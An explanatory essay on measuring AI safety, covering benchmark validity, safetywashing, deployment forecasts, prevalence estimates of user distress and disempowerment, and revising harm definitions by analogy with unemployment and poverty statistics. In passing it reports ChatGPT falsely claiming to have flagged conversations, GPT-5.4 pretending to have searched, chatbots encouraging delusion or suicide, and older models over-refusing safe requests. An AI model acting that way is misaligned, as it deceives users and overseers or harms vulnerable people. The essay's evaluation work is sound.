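Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what "valid" means. Stewart and colleagues follow a theory in which a test is valid only if the trait it is meant to measure exists and causes the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, instead ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. By their standard, the same HarmBench score can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Their standard is more useful for someone reading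 a system card.

| Claim about Model A | Is it enough to treat the score as an index? |
|---|---|
| It passed more of the 398 items than Model B | Yes |
| It did better on an agreed list of harms | Yes, if the list and its weights are defensible |
| It is more inclined to refuse harmful requests in general | No, this assumes a common tendency |
| It is safer on chemical weapons | No, this needs a separate score |
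| It will cause less harm in use | No, this needs evidence from outside the test |

The first claim is about something directly measurable, which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) call a criterion in *Measurement to Meaning*. Claims about criteria need much less support than claims about constructs. Stewart and colleagues also accept that a composite score can rank models overall and that this is sometimes enough.

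Calling the score an index makes its weights more important. Statisticians weight a price index by what households spend. HarmBench weights each subject by its number of items, so copyright makes up 25% of the score, chemical and biological harm 14%, and harassment 6%. Suppose a new model refuses 40 more copyright requests than its predecessor but helps with 20 more requests about chemical or biological weapons. Its score would rise by 5 percentage points, though few people would call it safer.

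### Safety scores and general ability

More capable models do better on most tests, including many that are supposed to measure safety. A company could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as the result of safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from this practice. The best evidence that a safety score measures more than general capability would be models of similar ability with clearly different scores, or safety training that raises the score without making the model more capable in other ways.

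Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for 26 chat models and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. In the selection below, a positive correlation means that more capable models had better safety scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
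| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get around safety training | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, a better score is poor evidence of separate progress on safety. The benchmark may still be right, because capable models may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. A low correlation proves even less about whether the benchmark is right, since random scores would also have one.

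Later work found that the relationship depends on how a test is scored and which models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with its score on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.16 for accuracy on the safe records alone.

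R-Judge's official score has a more basic fault. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. Developers should test a fixed answer like this, which takes a few minutes, before calculating any correlations.

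Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score. The score can't show how often it refused and how often it wasn't capable enough. A developer should record refusals and failed attempts separately, since a more capable successor could succeed at the tasks this model tried and failed.

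Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable small comparisons can be. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm scores and recognizing safe records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues, whose 2024 figures likewise describe 26 particular models, recommend checking the relationship again as training methods change.

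### Predicting behavior after release

A test can pass all these checks without predicting how a model behaves in real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three minimum conditions for such a prediction. The test must be large enough to detect differences that matter, its prompts must represent real use, and good results must also hold for prompts outside it. The direct way to check is to forecast the model's behavior before release and compare the forecast with what happens.

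OpenAI has done this for several versions of GPT-5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models respond to past ChatGPT conversations and used the results to forecast how often each type of misbehavior would occur. They compared their forecasts with those from the company's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before.

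When the frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual tests were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is a strong reason not to assume that a model with a better score on difficult prompts will misbehave less.

The forecasts of exact rates were less dependable. The researchers predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for the answer. They later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Across all 20 types of misbehavior, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, though they were more useful when a rate changed substantially.

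The same AI graders labeled both the simulated responses and the real ones. If a grader misses a certain kind of harmful answer, it will probably miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The study is good evidence that labels on simulated responses can predict labels on real ones, but it does not test whether the labels correspond to harm.

### The missing outside standard

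Statistical agencies can check a survey by interviewing some households again, comparing survey totals with a census, and matching people's answers to administrative records such as tax files. These sources also have errors, but usually different ones from the survey's. If a person reports no job but an employer's payroll lists them as working that week, someone can investigate which is right.

Researchers mostly compare safety labels with other labels. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate jailbreak test and found a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge. This is encouraging, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests and use judge models from OpenAI. Of the 445 benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review, only 31.2% included a comparison to a more realistic setting.

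Yu and colleagues estimated what a benchmark failure might cost in lawsuits. They started with GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on copyright items in HarmBench and imagined a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. They assumed that about 1% of queries would be relevant attempts, that 0.2% of infringements would lead to legal action, and that each case would cost about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as about $10,000 because the estimate is only meant to be right to the nearest power of ten. Testing it would require data on a company's actual legal claims and payments.

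None of these comparisons uses recorded injuries, complaints from users or other evidence of what happened to people. Without such evidence, the size of a change in a score is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23, which may not mean that people's exposure to harm has halved.

Studies of users could provide some of the missing evidence. Weidinger and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a model produces false statements, whether those statements mislead people, and whether they damage public knowledge more widely. Researchers could ask readers of the answer about safer injection what they understood and what they would do next. If most readers came away less likely to inject, the label "harmful" would look doubtful.

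A company could also check whether conversations labeled harmful lead to more complaints than similar conversations labeled harmless. This would work better for dangerous medical advice, which the user may complain about, than for help with a poisoning, because a user who wanted that help will not complain about getting it. Police or hospital records might reveal the poisoning, but matching them to private conversations would raise serious privacy problems. The most severe harms are also probably too rare to appear in a small sample.

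Even a successful match would be harder to interpret than a match between a survey and a payroll. The payroll shows whether the person had a job, which is what the survey was measuring. A hospital record might show that someone was injured after reading the answer about injection, but not whether they would have been injured without reading it.

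## Estimating how often harm occurs in real use

In October 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an automated grader found that 91% of the model's responses met the company's standards. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* treated the remaining 9% as the failure rate in public use, saying that OpenAI trains its tools to direct people to crisis helplines but "admits this doesn't happen 9% of the time".

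OpenAI had not admitted this. The grader checked several safety conditions, not only whether a response mentioned a helpline, and OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly. Suppose the model fails 9% of these hard cases and 0.1% of easier ones. Its test score would be the same whether 2% or 50% of real conversations about suicide were hard, but it would fail about 0.3% of all such conversations in the first case and about 4.6% in the second.

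To estimate how often harm occurs, a company needs a defined population, a random sample from it, a unit of count and an estimate of the error. Pinterest has all four in its daily measurement of content that breaks its rules, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The population is every item that somebody saw that day. The unit is a view, so a harmful picture with 10,000 views counts for far more than one with three:

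prevalence = views of violating items / views of all items

An AI model labels the sampled items, and the company's dashboards show each estimate with a 95% confidence interval.

AI companies can measure how often harm occurs by user, conversation or message. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations of ten messages in a week, and one person has one dangerous conversation containing five harmful messages. Harm then affects 0.1% of users and appears in 0.01% of conversations and 0.005% of messages.

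Reports of harm rates need to define the population just as carefully. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) states that its usage figures cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and exclude business and education products. Without such a note, readers can't tell whether a harm rate describes office workers, teenagers or both.

### Two counts of Britain's unemployed

Britain has long had two measures of unemployment. One of them, the claimant count, is the number of people who claim benefits because they are out of work. It comes from administrative records, so it has no sampling error and is available even for small towns. But it leaves out people who are looking for work and aren't entitled to benefits, for example because their partner earns too much.

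In the 1980s the government changed the rules repeatedly. In 1982 officials switched from counting everyone who had registered for work to counting only benefit claimants. From 1983 many men over 60 no longer had to sign on as available for work, and in 1988 most 16- and 17-year-olds lost their entitlement to benefits. Each change lowered the count. Some had ordinary administrative reasons, but together they made it hard to tell how much of a fall in the figures was real.

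The Labour Force Survey avoids this problem. Interviewers contact a random sample of households, whether or not anyone there claims benefits, and ask about work and job search. But the survey depends on people answering. Prospect's *Why the data driving government can't be trusted* (2025) reports that the response rate fell from close to 70% to 37% over several decades before the pandemic. It then dropped to 13% in the third quarter of 2023 and had recovered to just under 26% by August 2025.

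A low response rate distorts a survey most when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a survey contacts 1,000 people in their fifties and early sixties, of whom 300 are not working. If 22% of the workers and 32% of the non-workers answer, the survey reaches 154 workers and 96 non-workers, so 38% of respondents are out of work instead of 30%. Contacting twice as many people would reduce the random error but not this bias. Statisticians can adjust for age or region because they know these for the whole population, but it is much harder to adjust for employment, which the survey is trying to measure.

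Something like this may have happened after the pandemic, when the survey showed hundreds of thousands of older people missing from the workforce. Ministers and Parliament debated the reasons. Prospect points out that people who have stopped working may simply be easier to reach for a long interview. The Office for National Statistics conceded that its survey no longer met the standard for a "national statistic".

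An AI company can draw a random sample of stored conversations without asking anyone to fill in a questionnaire. If it relies on complaints or ratings instead, it has the weaknesses of both British measures, because its rules determine what people can report and only some people respond.

### Incidents that somebody reported

In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions for reporting AI harm. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or other legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

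By these definitions, the answer about safer injection is at most a hazard until someone is harmed by following it. Most safety labels concern hazards, while incident databases mostly record past events, so a benchmark's harm rate and a count of incidents measure different things, even if both are accurate.

Rowe and colleagues describe two large collections of AI incidents. The OECD's monitor uses AI models to find incidents in international news and lists more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers to submit reports from news, industry and academic sources, has more than 1,600. The tenfold difference comes mostly from how each one collects cases, and neither total measures how common harm is.

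Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and in August 2025 his family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the suicide. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the case based on published commentary on the lawsuit. A similar death would probably go unrecorded if the family never saw the conversations or chose not to sue. As with police-recorded crime, the number of incidents in the database depends on what people notice and decide to report.

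People can also believe they have reported a harm when they have not. Fortune (2025) covered how ChatGPT drew a user named Brooks into a delusion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the conversations and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely claimed to have flagged them to OpenAI. Automatic alerts can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on safeguards that should have warned parents and did not.

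Companies overlook harms they don't look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not signs of psychological distress, so the company did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

Dobi and colleagues found that the measured prevalence of prohibited content on Pinterest correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report harmful content that they went looking for. Incident reports are still the best way to learn that a new kind of harm exists and how it came about, and a single well-documented death can justify changing a product. But reports may increase only because journalists have become more interested.

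### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The company wrote a detailed guide to the signs of each and reviewed its definitions with outside experts.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
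| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the figures imply about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Futurism reported that 2.4 million users were confiding suicidal thoughts, twice the 1.2 million above. Adding the users who seemed emotionally attached to ChatGPT gives the same total, but they are a different group, and OpenAI warned that the groups overlap.

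The share also depends on the period over which it is measured. Among people who used ChatGPT every week for a year, the share who had at least one such conversation during the year would be 0.15% if the same people had them every week, but 7.8% if different people had them each week. The weekly figure isn't enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI's announcement gives no sample size or margin of error, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may "change materially" as the methods improve. The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether users were showing signs of psychosis. There is no equivalent figure for the labels behind the prevalence estimates.

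Arise News quotes Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, as saying that 0.07% may sound small but is significant across a population. He is right about how many people may need help, but it doesn't follow that ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been distressed anyway, and some may have received good advice.

Estimating harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced undesired responses in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but does not give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 40% to 14%, and the second would leave four times as many people with a bad response.

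Later updates have not filled these gaps. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raises the reported number of weekly users to more than 900 million and describes new tests with simulated conversations, but has no new prevalence figures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) has none either, but it explains that some dangers become visible only when someone connects several conversations, which is a good argument against using the message as the only unit of measurement.

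Other people still cite the figures from October 2025. A STAT article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) says the figures may be imprecise and come mostly from a time when people typed to chatbots. They may not hold for people who talk to chatbots aloud.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic estimated a less familiar harm and gave much more detail about its method. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to a romantic partner might be giving up control over whether their actions match their values, or might just dislike writing.

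A transcript rarely shows whether the user was actually disempowered, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, the potential is mild if the AI fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot.

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations drawn at random from Claude's consumer product between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233.

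Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with this potential. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and came back to write "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%).

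These intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the model that did the rating. To check for mistakes, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". With only one human rater, the check also doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

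The 50 conversations came from users who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers included extra severe cases. This makes the sample useful for testing whether a model recognizes severe cases, but poorly suited to measuring how often it raises false alarms in ordinary use. The small screening model's error rate may not apply to the main sample either. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the model wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. It discarded 78% of that test set overall, compared with 93% of the main sample.

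Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates. They think their figures for harm that actually happened are probably too low, because people may regret something without telling Claude. This is plausible as long as false alarms are few, but they tested the classifiers behind these figures on only a handful of examples.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. If many programmers switched to another product, Claude's rate would rise even if its behavior stayed the same. A comparison with ChatGPT would have to account for differences in use, definitions and units.

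User ratings would have been a poor substitute for the random sample. People gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation, presumably because they enjoyed being agreed with. Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to study change over time, because Anthropic keeps them longer. Among these, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. People may also have had fewer ordinary faults to complain about as models improved, which would make conversations like these a larger share of what they rated.

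The main figures describe one week in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations, so they can't be applied to newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers have published their rating instructions, which lets others repeat the measurement on conversations from later models or other companies.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Both companies were looking for something that occurs in fewer than two cases in a thousand. At that rate, even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a sensitivity of 99% (it flags 99% of harmful conversations) and a specificity of 99% (it passes 99% of harmless ones).

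| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 | 10,980 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 | 989,020 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of conversations, 11 times the true rate of harm, and 91% of the flags are false. The share of conversations flagged is therefore a very poor estimate of how common harm is. The classifier is still useful for finding harm, because a reviewer who reads flagged conversations will find harmful ones about 90 times as often as a reviewer who reads randomly selected ones.

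Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for screening tests in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models:

estimated true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, the corrected estimate is (1.098% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

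Nobody knows the specificity exactly, so the next table varies the assumed specificity and keeps the flags and sensitivity the same.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | Just below zero |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.20% |
| 99.2% | 0.30% |
| 100% | 1.11% |

Raising the assumed specificity from 99% to 99.2% triples the estimated rate of harm, and lowering it to 98.9% gives an impossible result. To measure a specificity of about 99% to within 0.1 percentage points, a company would need people to check roughly 38,000 harmless conversations.

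Researchers usually have far fewer labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge correctly classified 91 of the 94 pairs that did not, a specificity of 96.8%, but with so few pairs the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The study properly accounted for this uncertainty by recalculating its corrected results 10,000 times with slightly different error rates and reporting the spread. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in AI models, does much the same. The spread becomes very wide with a weak judge because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, the correction is unstable when its denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is small. If sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, an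 error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the estimate by five points.

In Anthropic's study, Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations severe for distorting beliefs. A false positive rate of only 0.05% would account for about two-thirds of these, and a check of 50 conversations can't rule that rate out. The false positive rate can't be much higher than 0.076%, though, because the total includes any false positives.

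A low total doesn't rule out missed cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge model that caught only about a fifth of the faults in AI agents handling customers' transactions. In one comparison, the judge reported no faults at all. If a judge like that flags nothing in 1,000 conversations, up to about 1.5% of them could still be faulty. Calculating this limit requires knowing the judge's sensitivity, which has to come from human checks.

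Dobi and colleagues reduce these problems through their choice of what to label. Their system is more likely to select items that are popular or look risky, then weights each item less the more likely it was to be selected. They measure the labeling model's errors on items chosen the same way, so the error rates apply to the content people see. They normally report the uncorrected figure internally, but apply the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

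An AI company could do something similar by having people review one in ten flagged conversations and one in 1,000 of the rest. In the example, reviewers would read about 1,100 flagged conversations and find about 99 harmful ones, each representing ten flagged conversations that were harmful. They would also read about 990 unflagged conversations and most likely find no harmful ones. But that result is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.3% among unflagged conversations, or about 3,000 missed conversations, three times as many as the classifier caught. Most of the remaining uncertainty would therefore come from unflagged conversations, so the company should spend more of its reviewers' time on them.

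## Revising the definition without losing comparability

A company that measures harm will eventually want to change its rules, because people find new uses for its models and raters keep disagreeing about an unclear instruction. Even an improvement to the rules creates a break in series, a point where the method changed, so readers can't directly compare the figures before and after it. If the harm rate rises from 4% to 5% in the year of the change, the model may have become more dangerous or the rules may have become stricter.

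The usual remedy is an overlap test, in which statisticians run the old and new methods side by side to measure how much the change moves the figure. The test for the US unemployment survey took more than a decade to arrange, and its first result was misleading.

### Test questions that lowered unemployment

Around 1980 the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau tested new questions that the Levitan Commission had recommended. They put the questions to a small separate panel of households and compared the results with those from the existing questionnaire. The staff did not intend any of the new questions to change who counted as employed or unemployed. Yet Hamel and Tucker report that measured unemployment and the share of people with jobs were both somewhat lower with the test questionnaire throughout the trial.

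Nobody could explain this effect. The wording may have caused it, but the panel was also small, covered only a few parts of the country, and had developed procedural problems over time. The agencies had doubled the panel to 3,200 households a month, then cut it back to 1,600 in mid-1981 when they lost funding. A later trial, limited mostly to the questions about discouraged workers, also had an unexplained effect on the main figures.

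Staff at both agencies concluded that they could not safely introduce major changes without a national overlap test of at least 10,000 households a month for at least a year, plus time for interviewers to get used to the new questions. There was no money for a test of that size, so they left the questionnaire mostly unchanged.

Delaying a revision doesn't guarantee comparable figures either. *The CPS after the Redesign* (Polivka and Miller, 1998) describes two problems with the old survey. Interviewers chose the opening question by the respondent's appearance, asking someone who seemed to be a homemaker about "keeping house or something else" and most other adults about "working or something else". People also once understood "layoff" as a temporary break before an employer recalled them, but by the late 1980s most took it to mean losing the job for good, so the same wording no longer meant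 the same thing.

### The parallel survey

The overlap test began in July 1992 and ran for 18 months. Each month, interviewers with laptops gave the new questionnaire to about 12,000 households, while the main survey of 60,000 households kept using the old one, mostly on paper. In 1993 the unemployment rate in the parallel survey averaged 0.45 percentage points higher than in the main survey, although Cohany and colleagues note that the monthly gap ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

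The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the published unemployment rate to jump by about half a percentage point when it switched survey methods in January 1994. It also adjusted for other differences between the old and new surveys. New population figures from the 1990 census, for example, would add another 0.10 points. Its best estimate of the total effect was 0.56 points.

It could not separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the laptops, because the new questionnaire was too complicated for paper and there was no funding to put the old one on a computer.

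### Running the old method in reverse

After the switch, the Bureau continued the parallel survey for five more months but gave it the old questionnaire, so the two surveys had swapped methods. If the new method raised measured unemployment, the rate in the parallel survey should then have dropped below the rate in the main survey, but it stayed higher.

Something about the parallel survey itself evidently raised the rate, whichever questionnaire the interviewers used. Supervisors suggested in focus groups that this was because interviewers on the main survey had more households to cover and so less time to go back to people who had not responded. The two surveys also drew their samples differently, and people may have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment.

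Call the effect of the parallel survey p and the effect of the new method m. The gap between the surveys (parallel minus main) was then:

gap in 1992–93 = p + m

gap in 1994 = p − m

The test of 1992–93 gave only the sum of the two effects, and the Bureau had in practice read all of it as m. With both gaps, it is possible to solve for each effect:

m = (gap in 1992–93 − gap in 1994) / 2

Polivka and Miller used a fuller version of this calculation that allowed for sampling error. They estimated p at 0.41 points and m at 0.079, which correspond to gaps of about 0.49 and 0.33. The standard error of m was 0.076, so the redesign had no statistically significant effect on the total unemployment rate. The new method may have raised the rate by up to about 0.2 points or not at all.

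This answer assumes that p was the same in both periods. It might not have been, since 88% of the households in the parallel survey had already answered the new questionnaire when they first got the old one. If that had affected their answers, the gap should have changed as new households joined, but it did not shrink. The best reason to trust the result is probably that a separate estimate, based on employers' records and unemployment insurance claims, also put the effect of the change at about 0.08 points.

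An AI company could easily repeat the Bureau's first mistake. Suppose it tries out new instructions with a small, closely supervised team while its regular raters continue with the old ones. If the small team flags more responses, the cause may be the new instructions or the closer supervision. The company could separate the two effects by having the teams swap instructions halfway through.

### The same total with different parts

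Although the total barely moved, some of its parts changed a great deal. Polivka and Miller calculated two sets of factors for converting old figures to the new basis, one to multiply by and one to add.

| Measure | 1993, old method | Multiply by | Or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.8% | 1.009 | 0.079 points |
| Unemployment rate, men 65 and older | 3.2% | 1.69 | 1.93 points |
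| Share of the unemployed returning to the labor force | 24.6% | 1.308 | 7.79 points |
| Share of the unemployed entering it for the first time | 10.0% | 0.622 | −4.01 points |

Retired people had often complained that the old survey was tedious. The new one let them say they were retired and then asked whether they wanted a job, which may have led more of them to mention that they had been looking for work. The last two rows partly reflect a change of definition in 1994, which reclassified job seekers who had only ever worked part time from new entrants to reentrants. Polivka and Miller found that the redesign also raised the measured share of women with jobs and lowered it for men. None of these changes can be seen from the headline rate alone.

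The choice between multiplying and adding matters when the old figure is far from its 1993 level. For men over 65, multiplying gives 5.4% in 1993 and adding gives 5.1%. In a year when the old rate was 5%, multiplying would give 8.5% and adding 6.9%. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplying for comparisons over long periods, because the size of the adjustment then depends on the level of unemployment. But the overlap covered less than two years, so it can't show which method is right for a recession in the 1970s.

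The Bureau left its official published rates unchanged and provided the factors for anyone who wanted to compare rates from before and after the break. In a note on the online copy of Cohany and colleagues' article, it also warned that some of the first estimates were later found to be inaccurate and directed readers to the newer ones.

### Two poverty rates

The US government avoided a break in its poverty statistics by keeping the old measure and adding a second one. The official measure still uses Mollie Orshansky's thresholds, updated for inflation, and counts only cash income before taxes. If Congress expanded food assistance or tax credits for poor families, the official poverty rate would not directly reflect the help.

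The Federal Register's *Developing a Supplemental Poverty Measure* (2010) announced a measure to address such problems and said it would not replace the official one. The Supplemental Poverty Measure, first released in 2011, bases its thresholds on what families have recently spent on food, clothing, housing, utilities, and phone and internet service, and adjusts them for local housing costs. It counts tax credits and noncash benefits as resources, and subtracts taxes, work expenses, and child care and medical costs.

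According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the official poverty rate fell from 10.7% in 2024 to 10.2% in 2025, while the supplemental rate was 13.1%, not significantly changed from 2024. The two rates have diverged since 2022. *Simplifying SPM Poverty Thresholds* (2026) attributes this mainly to the annual updating of the supplemental thresholds, which follow living standards as well as prices. Politicians can therefore truthfully say either that poverty fell or that it didn't, depending on the measure they cite. But keeping both measures gives researchers an official series going back to 1959 and a second measure that statisticians can improve without disrupting that series.

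Officials have tried to improve the Supplemental Poverty Measure several times, not always successfully. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found errors in its thresholds, which the Census Bureau (2026) traced to changes of method introduced in 2021. *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) gives corrected rates for all six years. They are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower for the first five years and slightly higher for 2024. The Census Bureau's original report for 2024, *Poverty in the United States*, now has a note linking to the correction.

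The Census Bureau routinely makes smaller adjustments. It first published an official poverty rate of 10.6% for 2024. According to *Effect of Vintage 2025 Population Controls* (2026), it then reweighted the 2024 data with newer population estimates to make them comparable with the 2025 data. This raised the 2024 rate to 10.7%, and the fall to 10.2% in 2025 is now measured from that revised figure.

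### Replacing a test that became too easy

AI companies can also publish an old measure beside a new one, but a safety test stops being useful sooner than a poverty line does. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models performed almost perfectly on the company's standard test of disallowed requests, so the test could no longer show progress. OpenAI published those results alongside results from a harder set of longer conversations, warned that scores on the harder set would be lower, and announced that it would soon stop publishing results from the standard test.

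This is good practice, and the reason for the change is convincing, but a test that nearly every model passes can't be linked to a harder one. If two models both score 99% on the old test but 70% and 90% on the new one, no conversion factor can turn the old scores into the new ones. The best time to start running both tests is before the old one stops distinguishing between models.

The system card also notes that its scores for existing models such as o3 come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The comparison within the card is fair, but a time series built by copying one figure from each card may mix different versions of the same model.

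In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. Neither test had existed when it released the August version of GPT-5, so it ran both on that version retrospectively. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of acceptable responses:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
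| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

Without the retrospective run, readers would have had no baseline. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts the older model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the older model's failures, the older model would score 0% and the newer one about 90%, although neither is safer. The October update was probably a real improvement, since scores also rose in 10 of the 11 existing categories, though by at most 12.5 points. To measure the size of the improvement, OpenAI would need prompts chosen without regard to either model's performance.

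### From refusing prompts to judging outputs

Changing the definition of a violation is harder to handle than changing the prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the definition for GPT-5. The earlier policy on crime required a model to refuse if the user's prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, whereas under the new one graders ask whether the response "would materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

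Yuan and colleagues explain the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. The older model, o3, answered the prompt that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. They considered outright refusal appropriate for the models of 2023, but thought it prevented more capable models from giving safe, general information.

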